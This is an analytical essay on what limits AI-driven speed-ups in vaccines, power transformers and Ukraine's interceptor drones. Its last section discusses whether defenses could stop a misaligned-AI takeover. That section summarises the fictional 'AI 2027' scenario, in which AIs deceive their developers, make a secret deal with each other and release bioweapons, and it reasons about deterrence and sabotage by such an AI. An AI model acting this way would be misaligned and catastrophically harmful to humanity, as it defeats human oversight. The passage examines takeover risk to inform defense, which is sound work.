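Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. By 13 January, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had finalized the design of their vaccine. It contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that instructs the body's cells to make one of the virus's proteins, so that the immune system learns to recognize that protein. US regulators authorized the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence was published.

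| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making the first batch for trials | 13 January to 7 February | 25 | 7.3% |
| Checking the batch and getting permission to start | 7 February to 16 March | 38 | 11.1% |
| Early trials and preparation of the large one | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | 38.9% |
| Large trial | 27 July to 30 November | 126 | 36.8% |
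| Review by the regulator | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | 5.3% |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days at most. Trials took three quarters of the time. The vaccine that millions of people received in 2021 was essentially the one scientists had chosen in January 2020. They spent the rest of that year establishing that it was safe and effective and learning to make it in quantity.

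The two-day design relied on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses, from which researchers knew which protein to use and how to keep it stable. Design can take much longer for an unfamiliar type of virus. Scientists have looked for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s without success. AI could save years in such cases, though every promising design would still need to go through trials.

### Why the trials took so long

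The large trial had about 30,000 volunteers. Half received the vaccine and half an injection of salt water, and the researchers waited for people to catch COVID-19 in everyday life. By the final analysis, 185 people in the salt-water group and 11 in the vaccine group had fallen ill. Since the groups were the same size, the vaccine had prevented about 1 − 11/185, or 94 percent, of cases.

How long a vaccine trial takes depends on how quickly volunteers fall ill. Suppose a trial needs 150 cases among 15,000 unvaccinated volunteers. If 0.5 percent of them fall ill each month, it takes two months, but if only 0.1 percent do, it takes ten. A good forecast of where infections will rise can therefore save a lot of time by helping researchers choose trial sites. Johnson & Johnson used computer models to choose sites for its trial in 2020.

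Safety monitoring sets a minimum trial length that no forecast can reduce. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the regulator wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the second. Even if all 30,000 had enrolled on the first day, the trial would have taken about 89 days. Enrollment actually lasted until late October, and the trial took 126 days.

If AI had made the design instant, filled the trial with volunteers on its first day and cut the regulator's review from 18 days to two, authorization would have come 55 days earlier, on day 287. Faster recruitment accounts for 37 of those days, the shorter review for 16 and instant design for two, so AI would have helped far more in 2020 by finding volunteers than by designing vaccines.

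### From authorization to vaccination

Moderna began large-scale production during the trials, with the US government bearing the financial risk. Even so, the company did not finish delivering the first 100 million doses until the end of March 2021, just over 100 days after authorization. Doses had to be shipped frozen to pharmacies and vaccination centers, where someone had to inject each one.

Half of American adults had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 18 April 2021, a deployment lag of 121 days from Moderna's authorization. Reaching 70 percent took another 106 days, until 2 August. At first people competed for appointments, but by early summer there were plenty of doses and too few people who wanted them. Speeding up vaccination then depended on persuading more people rather than making more doses.

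Poorer countries waited much longer for COVID-19 vaccines. IFP calls the vaccination campaign the fastest in history but notes that low-income countries still needed more than two years to reach adequate coverage. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and many poorer countries also lacked freezers and staff.

Half of US adults had received a first dose 463 days after the sequence was published. Designing the vaccine took about two of those days, or 0.4 percent of the time.

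### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, adopted the goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. For vaccines, the goal is met when one is ready for first authorization and large-scale manufacture, so the 100 days exclude most of the delivery. Buterin's one-month goal was more demanding because it included delivery.

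The plan for cutting 342 days of work to 100 is to do most of it beforehand. CEPI, an international foundation that funds vaccines against epidemics, wants researchers to start now on developing prototype vaccines for about 25 virus families and testing them on people. If a new virus belonged to one of these families, scientists would only have to adapt the prototype. Early trials could then be shorter, because doctors would already know a lot about the dose and side effects.

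Hospitals would also agree in advance to take part in trials, and regulators would agree on what evidence they need. Researchers would look for measurements, such as the level of certain antibodies in the blood, that reliably predict whether a person is protected. They could then test a vaccine by taking blood samples a few weeks after vaccination instead of waiting for people to fall ill.

If a vaccine were ready on day 100 and delivery went as it did in 2021, half of American adults would have had a dose by day 221 instead of day 463. This is optimistic, because manufacturers in 2020 had months to build up stocks while the trials ran. A faster trial would leave fewer doses in stock at authorization, so factories would have to produce them faster too.

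The latest progress report from IPPS, the secretariat that tracks the mission, is the *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), which concludes that the target "is not yet achievable in many areas". The report lists gaps in tests, treatments and vaccines themselves, although Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness* takes "many areas" to mean many regions of the world. Many candidate products are stuck in early development, and treatments have lost the most funding. Nobody has properly tested the arrangements for starting a response quickly.

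The world made some progress in 2025. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May, although in January 2026 they were still negotiating its rules for sharing pathogen samples. Africa has set up a common medicines agency, and several African manufacturers are adding vaccine capacity. But IPPS's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) calls the world's readiness increasingly fragile, and IPPS's own mandate ends in March 2027.

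### Where AI has helped so far

IPPS expects AI to speed up the development of tests, treatments and vaccines, and most of its examples concern design and surveillance. One is VaxSeer, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology system that predicts which flu strains the next vaccine should target. A comparison published in August 2025 tested its choices against the official ones for ten past flu seasons. For one type of flu, VaxSeer's choices would have matched the circulating viruses better in nine seasons. For another type, they would have matched at least as well in six.

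Flu vaccines take about six months to make, which is the only reason experts have to guess which strains will circulate. They choose the strains in February for the following winter, and the virus keeps changing in the meantime. VaxSeer improves the guess, but a factory that could deliver vaccines in six weeks would make much of the guessing unnecessary.

AI can increase vaccine production without new machines if it finds designs that work at lower doses. Moderna's original vaccine contained 100 micrograms of mRNA per dose, while the similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech contained 30. A factory that makes a fixed amount of mRNA can therefore produce more than three times as many of the smaller doses. Another MIT group reported in 2025 that it had used a model to find better versions of the tiny fat particles that carry mRNA into cells, but it tested them in the laboratory, not in people.

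In trials, AI has mostly saved time on paperwork. Pfizer says machine learning helped it prepare the data from its 2020 trial for analysis in 22 hours, a job that usually takes about a month. The US regulator gave its reviewers an AI assistant in June 2025 and reported that the assistant did some tasks in minutes instead of days, although employees soon complained that it invented studies. The review of Moderna's vaccine took 18 days, so even a perfect assistant could not have saved more time than that.

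A programme that began in Oxford in 2025 could save more time. Researchers there deliberately infect volunteers under medical supervision and use AI to search for signs of protection in their immune systems. If they find reliable signs, future trials might not have to wait for natural infections. The programme started with common bacteria, so it is too early to know whether the method will work for a new pandemic virus.

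### Approving the method in advance

The best evidence that preparing slow steps in advance speeds up deployment comes from 2022. On 30 June, the US regulator advised manufacturers to update their COVID-19 boosters to target the Omicron variants then spreading, and it authorized the new versions 62 days later, on 31 August. It did not require another 30,000-person trial because it already knew the mRNA method well and had human data on a similar booster. Regulators have handled yearly changes to the strains in flu vaccines in much the same way for decades.

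Since late 2022, US law has also allowed companies to reuse some safety and manufacturing data when they apply the same technology to a new product. But a new variant of a known virus is the easiest case. If nobody has vaccinated against a virus before, regulators may approve the method in advance and still not know whether the new vaccine protects people. They could accept less evidence in an emergency, but healthy people would then take a greater risk, and some would refuse the vaccine.

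Uptake can be low even when a vaccine is developed and distributed quickly. The 2022 boosters were in pharmacies within days of authorization, but only about 17 percent of Americans had taken one by the following May. More people would get vaccinated against a deadlier disease, as they did in early 2021.

Factories can also be ready in advance. Under a ten-year agreement with the British government, Moderna has built a plant in Oxfordshire that makes vaccines for ordinary use and could produce up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic. Regular use keeps the plant's staff in practice and its equipment working.

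Relying on a factory that rarely runs at full capacity is risky. In 2012 the US government contracted Emergent BioSolutions to keep a plant in Baltimore available for emergencies. When the plant had to make two COVID-19 vaccines at once in 2021, ingredients from one contaminated the other, ruining up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

### Preparation that governments cancelled

Preparation has to compete for money in years without an emergency. On 5 August 2025 the US health department announced it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that such vaccines protect poorly against infections like COVID-19 and flu, and preferred older methods that use whole viruses.

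Kennedy had a point about infection, since protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months and new variants weakened it further. But protection against severe illness, which matters most in a deadly pandemic, lasted much better. mRNA's main advantage for preparedness is that a factory can switch to a new vaccine by changing the sequence, whereas manufacturers of whole-virus vaccines have to grow the virus first, which usually takes months.

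The department had already cancelled contracts worth about $766 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine in May 2025. The vaccine was ready for a large trial, and in December CEPI agreed to contribute up to $54 million so that the trial could go ahead. The US government also closed a program for better COVID-19 vaccines and a network of research centers for antiviral drugs. According to IPPS, other donors, including Britain, Germany and France, have also reduced funding for international health and research.

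These cuts affect work that must happen before a crisis. If a new flu virus appeared next year, an AI might design a vaccine in minutes, but it couldn't recover the months that a trial in 2025 would have saved. A government could restore the money in a week, but researchers would still need time to recruit volunteers, and a manufacturer that had dismissed its staff would have to train replacements.

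## Equipment that must be built and installed: power transformers and interceptor drones

Unlike vaccine doses, which factories make in millions of identical copies, nearly every large power transformer has a different design, and American buyers usually wait more than two years for delivery. Ukraine went from showing a prototype interceptor drone to receiving nearly a thousand finished ones a day in little more than a year. Transformers and drones are both hardware, so the need to build physical things can't explain the whole difference in speed.

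### An order for a transformer

Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance travel and lower it again for homes and factories. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a US Department of Energy presentation, reports that the largest weigh about 400 tons and that many stand in isolated, unprotected places. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The utility rerouted power and avoided a blackout, but repairs took 27 days. If attackers destroyed the transformers at several important substations at once, a region could lose much of its power until replacements arrived.

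| Step | What happens | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Order | the utility picks an approved supplier and gets a production slot | the paperwork, but not the wait for a slot |
| Design | engineers calculate the core, windings and cooling, and the utility approves the drawings | yes |
| Materials | the factory buys special steel, copper and parts | very little |
| Winding and assembly | workers wind the copper coils, stack the steel core and dry the insulation | very little without better robots |
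| Testing | the factory applies very high voltages, including artificial lightning | only the analysis |
| Transport | a special railcar or trailer carries the transformer without its oil | only route planning and permit applications |
| Installation | a crew refits the outer parts, adds oil and tests everything again | very little |

A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up so that it loses little energy when magnetized. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* that only one American mill makes it. Patel (2026) reports in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* that bushings, the insulated connectors that carry current through the transformer's tank, had their own two-year waits in September. A factory with a perfect design and available workers would still have to wait for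 them.

A mid-2025 survey by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, cited in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, found an average wait of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the ones that connect power stations to the grid. For the highest-capacity units the wait can be four years, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). A large transformer costs several million dollars. Wood Mackenzie found that prices had risen 77 percent since 2019, and pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) gives a similar figure of 79 percent from the research firm BloombergNEF.

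Four years ago the typical wait was about six months, according to Tuddenham. Building a transformer is unlikely to have become much slower since then, so perhaps 100 weeks of the 128-week wait are spent waiting for a production slot and materials. The number may be lower, because the largest units always took longer than six months.

This limits how much time AI can save. If AI cut the design work from eight weeks to one, the buyer would get the transformer at most seven weeks sooner, and probably no sooner from a factory with a full order book, because the winding hall would be just as busy. The factory would also finish the same number of transformers each year. AI could do more by helping utilities use their existing transformers for longer, for example by analyzing data from cheap sensors that measure the load in real time.

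The queue for transformers may get longer. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (2026), a study by Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao of Johns Hopkins University, forecasts that the United States will be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high, and about 25 percent short if trade is also disrupted. With modest growth in demand, there would be enough. Manufacturers are expanding, but Siemens Energy's first US plant for large transformers won't start production until early 2027, and Hitachi Energy's new plant in Virginia is due in 2028.

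Patrick Tarver, a broker interviewed by POWER Magazine, denies that there is a shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings, and he blames utilities' supplier lists and internal rules for longer waits. Tarver sells transformers, and the magazine could not easily check his claim. If he is right, utilities could halve the wait by changing their rules, but a region without power would still wait a year.

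### Spares that fit

A utility with a spare transformer doesn't have to wait for a manufacturer to build one. In a 2012 trial, engineers moved three specially designed emergency transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running within a week. Transport and installation can therefore be quick when the equipment already exists and the route is already planned.

American utilities keep some spare transformers and have agreed to share them after an attack, but they don't publish the total, so outsiders can't tell how many substations they could restore. The government considered a national reserve and in 2017 decided to leave the matter to industry.

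Keeping a reserve of spare transformers is expensive because there are so many designs. Pereira puts the average at about 1.3 transformers per design. At that rate, a utility with 130 large transformers would have about 100 designs and would need up to 100 spares to have an exact match for any single loss. With ten standard designs, it would need only ten spares. The real difference is smaller because engineers can often make an imperfect match work. Standard designs would also let factories build transformers ahead of orders.

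In December 2024, the US Department of Energy selected nine projects to develop more flexible transformer designs, with a little over $20 million in total funding. More than 16 months later, the department was still negotiating the terms of the awards, according to Pereira's slides from April 2026.

### From a prototype to a thousand drones a day

Russia carried out about 56,700 air attacks on civilian targets in Ukraine in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2024, according to the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. Nearly all involved long-range drones, mostly Shahed-type drones, which carry explosives and crash into their targets. Ukraine stopped 98 percent of the long-range drones in February 2025 but only 80 percent in October.

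Cost was a large part of the problem. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) puts the price of a Patriot missile at over $3 million and a Shahed at as little as $35,000, so a defender who uses Patriots spends about 85 times as much as the attacker. An interceptor drone, which a pilot steers into the Shahed, costs $3,000 to $5,000. Ukrainian figures for its success rate range from just over 60 percent to 68 percent, so destroying one Shahed costs between $4,400 and $8,300 in interceptors, less than a quarter of the Shahed's lowest estimated price.

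Ukraine increased its supply of interceptors quickly:

- Autumn 2024: The Ukrainian group Wild Hornets showed an early interceptor, the Sting.
- July 2025: President Zelensky set a target for mass production.
- December 2025: The defense ministry received nearly 950 interceptors a day, or about 29,000 in the month, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine boosts daily interceptor drone supply*.
- January 2026: Production reached 1,500 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Started 2026 With Record Anti-Shahed Drone Production*, although Just Security gives a figure of up to 1,000.
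- February 2026: Interceptors accounted for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds that Ukraine shot down over Kyiv.
- April 2026: Defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that the armed forces had received twice as many interceptors in four months as in all of 2025, and that manufacturers could make two to three times as many as the forces needed (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months* (2026)).

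*As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that the share of drones Ukraine stopped recovered from 80.2 percent in December to 90 percent in March. It reached 91.5 percent in May. Interceptor drones were only part of the reason, since Ukraine also improved its other air defenses. *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills* (UNITED24 Media) credits interceptors with less than a third of the national total of air defense kills. All these figures come from one side in a war, but the trend is probably real because the same officials also reported the earlier decline.

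AI made a modest contribution. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine needs 3,000 intercepts monthly to match Russia's 100 Shaheds per day*, some interceptors have software that locks on to the target, so they keep working when Russia jams the pilot's radio link. Most of the speed came from how Ukraine designed, bought and built the drones.

### Russia's jet-powered answer

Ukraine's recovery lasted only a few months. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. These drones were faster, so Ukraine had to develop new interceptors. Its spare production capacity was of limited use until manufacturers had a model that could catch them.

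In September, Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of 2,730 jet drones, and roughly 1,230 got through. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that by early December it was stopping at least 80 percent. F-16 fighters accounted for 40 percent of the jet drones shot down, and they are short of missiles, so part of the improvement came from the expensive weapons that interceptor drones were supposed to spare. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jet drones got through in one week of late November, compared with about 70 drones of all other types. The United Nations counted 95 percent more civilian deaths in October 2026 than a year earlier, though missiles caused some of them.

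Russia also had to build its new drones, which gave Ukraine some time. Launches increased over several months, and a defender who had noticed the preparations could have started on new interceptors earlier. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to do so. Defenders get no such warning when an attacker copies a computer exploit to a thousand machines.

### What Ukraine changed in its purchasing

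Western weapons programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to use, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article published by the US Army War College. Ukraine bought its drones through several channels at once. Its defense ministry signed contracts with more than ten manufacturers instead of choosing one. Brave1, a government programme for new military technology, moved products from companies to combat units within weeks, and donor funds such as Come Back Alive could buy equipment within days. Developers worked close to the units using their products and updated the software during the fighting.

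Ruzic argues that peacetime governments can copy some of these methods but not the whole system, which depends on a threat that makes people accept unusual risks and loose rules. Whether the methods can be copied also depends on the product.

| | Large transformer | Interceptor drone |
|---|---|---|
| Price | several million dollars | $3,000–5,000 |
| Units per design | about 1.3 | thousands |
| Service life | decades | usually one flight |
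| Acceptable failures | almost none | about one in three |
| Time to learn whether a new design works | years | one night |

If a third of the interceptors of a new model miss, the crew can launch more and the manufacturer can change the next batch. A utility can't rely on replacements and later fixes in the same way, because a transformer has to run for 40 years. Each large transformer needs its own tests and certification, according to CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for electrical manufacturers.

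Ukraine could also build on its existing drone industry. By 2025 its workshops were making small attack drones in huge numbers, and interceptors use many of the same motors, batteries and cameras. A country without suppliers of these parts would have needed longer to produce interceptors.

### When intelligence is plentiful

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, expects physical limits to matter more as AI improves. His 2025 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point follows a weapon from an observation on the battlefield through research, design and testing to mass production. Skilled human thinking is now the scarcest input at every stage. If AI makes thinking plentiful, the scarce inputs will be laboratories, production lines, test ranges and networks that bring back data from the field.

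Suppose an AI proposes a hundred new materials in a day, but the only suitable laboratory can test two a week. The tests will take almost a year, and a better AI will help only if it proposes fewer bad materials. A second laboratory would save about six months.

Lavelle therefore wants governments to build manufacturing capacity before the designs exist. He recommends factories that can switch between products, with regular orders for cheap, short-lived equipment to keep them busy. Ukraine's experience supports this advice, since its manufacturers already had trained staff and working suppliers when they started on the jet problem. But a plant that makes drones can't switch to 400-ton transformers, so someone still has to guess which kind of equipment a future defense will need.

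His argument also assumes that robots will remain clumsy. If AI could run robots that did the work of electricians and factory workers, it could supply the physical labor as well.

### How fast robots could multiply

Binder (2026) makes the best case for this reply in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He argues that AI that can do all human mental work could also control machines, and that the machines would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaced labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. An economy that no longer needed human workers could use most of its output to build more factories and robots.

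Binder estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With the production methods of 2017, such an economy could double its output about once a year, or in under two years including construction delays. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years, because today's economy has few robots and few machines for making them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

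*The industrial explosion*, from the research organization Forethought, predicts that growth will speed up. It estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the first three doublings took a year each and the growth rate doubled after every third doubling, there would be eight times as many robots after three years and 64 times as many after four and a half. A reader objected that a factory running on solar panels can't copy itself faster than it collects the energy to do so.

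Robot production today is far below these levels. Factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which forecasts 806,000 for 2029. That is growth of 7 or 8 percent a year. Output of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from a very small base. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier (Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026)). Other counts range from 19,100, in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), to more than 40,000 from China alone, in 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Even the lowest count exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of about 16,000 for all of 2025.

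That estimate comes from Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, who also note that most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so buyers mainly want them for research and advertising. They ask what would happen if robots became truly useful and demand jumped at the end of 2027. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and over two years in most Western countries, although converting a car plant could take as little as six months. The scarcest parts would be precision gears for the joints, since the world makes only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

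Their forecast may be too low, because it leaves out robots that build robots and assumes that ordinary human managers run the expansion. Binder's forecast may be too high in the early years. His model of the build-up divides the economy into only 71 sectors, with metals as a single industry, so it can't show a shortage at the one American mill that makes transformer steel. Doubling the electricity supply in four years would require an enormous number of transformers, and Dvorkin and Yao expect a shortage of them if US power use grows by just 21 percent by 2030.

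Money and urgency can overcome such shortages, but not immediately. During the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. If AI-run robots remove the limit Lavelle describes, they will probably need several years of ordinary construction first. That delay matters for the claim that a rival AI could install defenses by 2030. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so defenders would also face higher prices during those years.

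### What money does for data centers

Data centers show how fast people can build when money is hardly a constraint. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up a computing center with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days, then doubled the number of chips in another 92. It used an empty appliance factory and brought in gas turbines on trailers because the local grid couldn't yet supply enough power. Most new data centers take about two years, but the Memphis case suggests that a determined owner can finish a large physical project in months by reusing a building and generating power on site.

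Developers who do need the grid can pay to get equipment sooner. Dvorkin warns that utilities now have to outbid data center companies that pay extra for speed (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Until new factories open, this money mostly changes who gets equipment first, so a utility that wants a spare waits longer. Data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the expected equipment shortfall. In the longer run, their orders may help everyone, because manufacturers expand when they can count on customers.

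Protective equipment rarely attracts such money because it earns nothing until something goes wrong and, as with DNA screening, most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Suppose a spare transformer costs a utility $1 million a year to finance and store, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of an attack that would cause a long blackout without the spare. If the blackout would cost the region $2 billion and the utility $50 million, the spare is worth $20 million a year to the region but only $500,000 a year to the utility, which therefore won't buy it.

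Air filters and germicidal lamps, which use ultraviolet light to disable airborne germs, would also have to be built and installed in millions of buildings. Ukraine's government paid for interceptors because drones were hitting its cities almost every night. Without visible attacks, officials have to justify the cost with an estimate of the risk, which critics can easily dispute.

A regulator could solve the problem for transformers by letting the utility add the cost of a spare to its customers' bills. For a utility with a million households, that would be about a dollar per household a year. At the average wait of 128 weeks, a spare ordered now would arrive in the middle of 2029.

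## Whether defenses could be in place before an AI takeover

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. A spare electrical transformer ordered today would arrive about a year before that attack. Buterin thinks people could have filters, sensors and other defenses working before the attack, because AI would speed up construction for defenders too. Kokotajlo accepts that such defenses could stop a particular attack, but he doubts that any AI able to build them in time would be on humanity's side.

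### The attack and its timetable

*AI 2027* has two endings, and the attack happens in the "race" ending. In autumn 2027 OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds signs that its best AI is working against it. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using the AI. The AI designs a successor that serves the AI's own aims, and American officials soon rely on the successor's advice.

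In 2028 the United States and China open special zones where AI plans the factories. By the end of the year, these factories make a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, make a secret deal and hand over to a joint successor, Consensus-1. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread quietly until almost everyone carries them, then a chemical spray makes them deadly, and drones kill the few survivors.

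Kokotajlo has since said that the authors expected events to go somewhat more slowly, and that a real conflict would be messier. In July he told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The AI in the scenario reaches that stage in August 2027, 34 months before the attack. If the later steps took as long as they do in the scenario, the attack would come in late 2031, a little under five years from now.

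### Sensors, lamps and filters by 2030

Buterin points out that people in the scenario can cure cancer and aging by 2029, yet they face the attack with roughly today's defenses. He admits that deploying many of his countermeasures that quickly would be unrealistic in the present world. But he argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can install "a bunch of sensors and lamps and filters in our buildings" by then.

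With some of the sensors, people would learn within hours that they were infected. Others would read genetic material in the environment and detect unknown viruses. Ordinary PCR tests can't do this because they only copy sequences their designers already know. A weapon that has to infect almost everyone unnoticed would then probably set off an alarm.

Buterin names three conditions for this to work:

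- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defenses at once.
- Consensus-1 has not persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless or wrong.

He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments buy their security systems from one supplier or develop them locally. For the second, he relies on his expectation that secure software will eventually favor defenders. For the third, he wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and warn them of manipulation. He concedes that universal adoption by 2030 would be very difficult, but thinks it might be enough for the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions to have these assistants.

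Defenses could also deter an AI from attacking even if they couldn't win a war. Buterin argues that a high probability of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Suppose such an AI has a 95 percent chance of keeping its position if it does nothing, and would lose everything in a failed attack. If it cares only about keeping its position, it gains from attacking only when the attack is more than 95 percent likely to succeed. Defenses that lowered the chance of success from 99 to 90 percent would then be enough to deter it.

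Deterrence would work less well against an AI that expected people to shut it down next year, because it would have little to lose. A patient AI might also wait until it found a way around the defenses. Consensus-1, for example, delays its attack for a long time to be sure of success.

### How much slower a disease would spread

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. For measles, the usual estimate is 12 to 18. If protective measures push the number below one, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

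Buterin guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate quarantine by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the airways' immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, near the top of the 10- to 20-fold range he considers achievable. Each measles case would then infect between 0.7 and 1 other people on average, which would stop or nearly stop the spread. With only a tenfold reduction, each case would infect 1.2 to 1.8 people, so measles would keep spreading.

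Cleaner air reduces the spread by the full factor of 4 only if all transmission happens in rooms with treated air. If only 30 percent does, the other 70 percent continues, as does a quarter of the 30 percent, for a total of 77.5 percent of the original transmission. Cleaner air then reduces the spread by a factor of only 1.3, and the total reduction falls from a factor of 18 to about 6.

| Share of transmission in treated rooms | Reduction from cleaner air | Total reduction | People infected per case, if 15 without protection |
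|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 18 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 13.8 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 0% | 1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Better equipment can't make up for leaving rooms untreated. Even if the lamps and filters stopped all transmission in the treated 30 percent, the defenses together would reduce transmission by a factor of 6.4 instead of 5.8. To stop a disease as contagious as measles, the defenders would have to treat the air in nearly every place where people infect each other, including homes, buses and small shops. If quarantine and the immune boost worked as well as Buterin supposes, they alone would stop a disease that each patient passes to three others.

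The multiplication assumes that the measures work independently, but they probably overlap. People who learn that they are infected stay at home, so most of their remaining contacts are with their families, and homes may be the last places to get filters. The factor of 3 also requires nearly everyone to take the tests and quarantine if they are positive. If only half did and the rest behaved as before, quarantine would reduce the spread by a factor of 1.5. With treated air covering 30 percent of transmission, the total reduction would then be a factor of 2.9.

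An average also hides differences between places. A disease could die out in a rich country with filters everywhere and keep spreading in a country without them. Stopping the spread also does not protect the people the attacker infects directly. At 0.83 new infections per case, each direct infection leads to about five more before the chain ends. If the attacker infected a million people in the first hours, about six million would catch the disease.

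Still, incomplete defenses could gain valuable time. Suppose the attacker infects 10,000 people and each round of infection takes ten days. If every patient infects 15 others, the disease needs about five rounds, or seven weeks, to reach eight billion people. If defenses cut that to 2.6 others, it needs about 14 rounds, or 20 weeks, even if we ignore that it would gradually run out of people to infect. The difference is about three months, close to the G7's 100-day goal for a vaccine. But the extra time is useful only if someone notices the disease early, so the sensors may matter more than they appear to in this calculation.

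An intelligent attacker would also adapt. In the comments on Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay, a reader named Viliam suggests that the AI could release the disease everywhere at once, poison the drinking water and send drones after anyone with good filters. Filters catch particles whatever their genetic sequence, so designing a germ that passes through them would be hard, and attacking by a route other than the air would be easier. Buterin acknowledges that his biological defenses don't cover mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules that immune systems might not recognize, but he thinks neither could kill everyone as suddenly as the attack in *AI 2027*.

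### A defender six months behind

The plan requires a second AI that is nearly as strong as the attacker's and trustworthy. Kokotajlo expects neither condition to be met. He thinks the leading companies will merge with their rivals, buy them or drive them out of business before 2030. Even if a trustworthy rival survived, he fears that being six months behind would be too much, because the stronger AI could think of an attack that the weaker one had missed, or sabotage the weaker one's preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI was automating its own research. But he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

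Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, replied that both the defenses and the takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so six months might not matter much. For the same reason, he thinks Buterin's argument should make people happier about a world where only one company manages to build a trustworthy AI, and less willing to merge all companies into a single project.

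Suppose the defenders' robots can treat the air in 1 percent of rooms in the first year, and their yearly output doubles every year after that. If growth is smooth, they have treated 2ᵗ − 1 percent of rooms after t years. Suppose also that every room accounts for an equal share of transmission.

| Time since the leading builder started | Leading builder | Builder six months behind |
|---|---|---|
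| 5 years | 31% of rooms, 5.9-fold reduction | 22% of rooms, 5.4-fold reduction |
| 6.5 years | 90% of rooms, 13.7-fold reduction | 63% of rooms, 8.5-fold reduction |

The delay hardly matters after five years, because neither builder has treated enough rooms to stop a very contagious disease. By six and a half years it matters a lot, because the leading builder has treated almost as many rooms in the previous six months as in the first five years. Davidson is therefore right about most of the construction period, but not the end. The example also doesn't address Kokotajlo's other worry, that a smarter AI would find an attack the filters can't stop.

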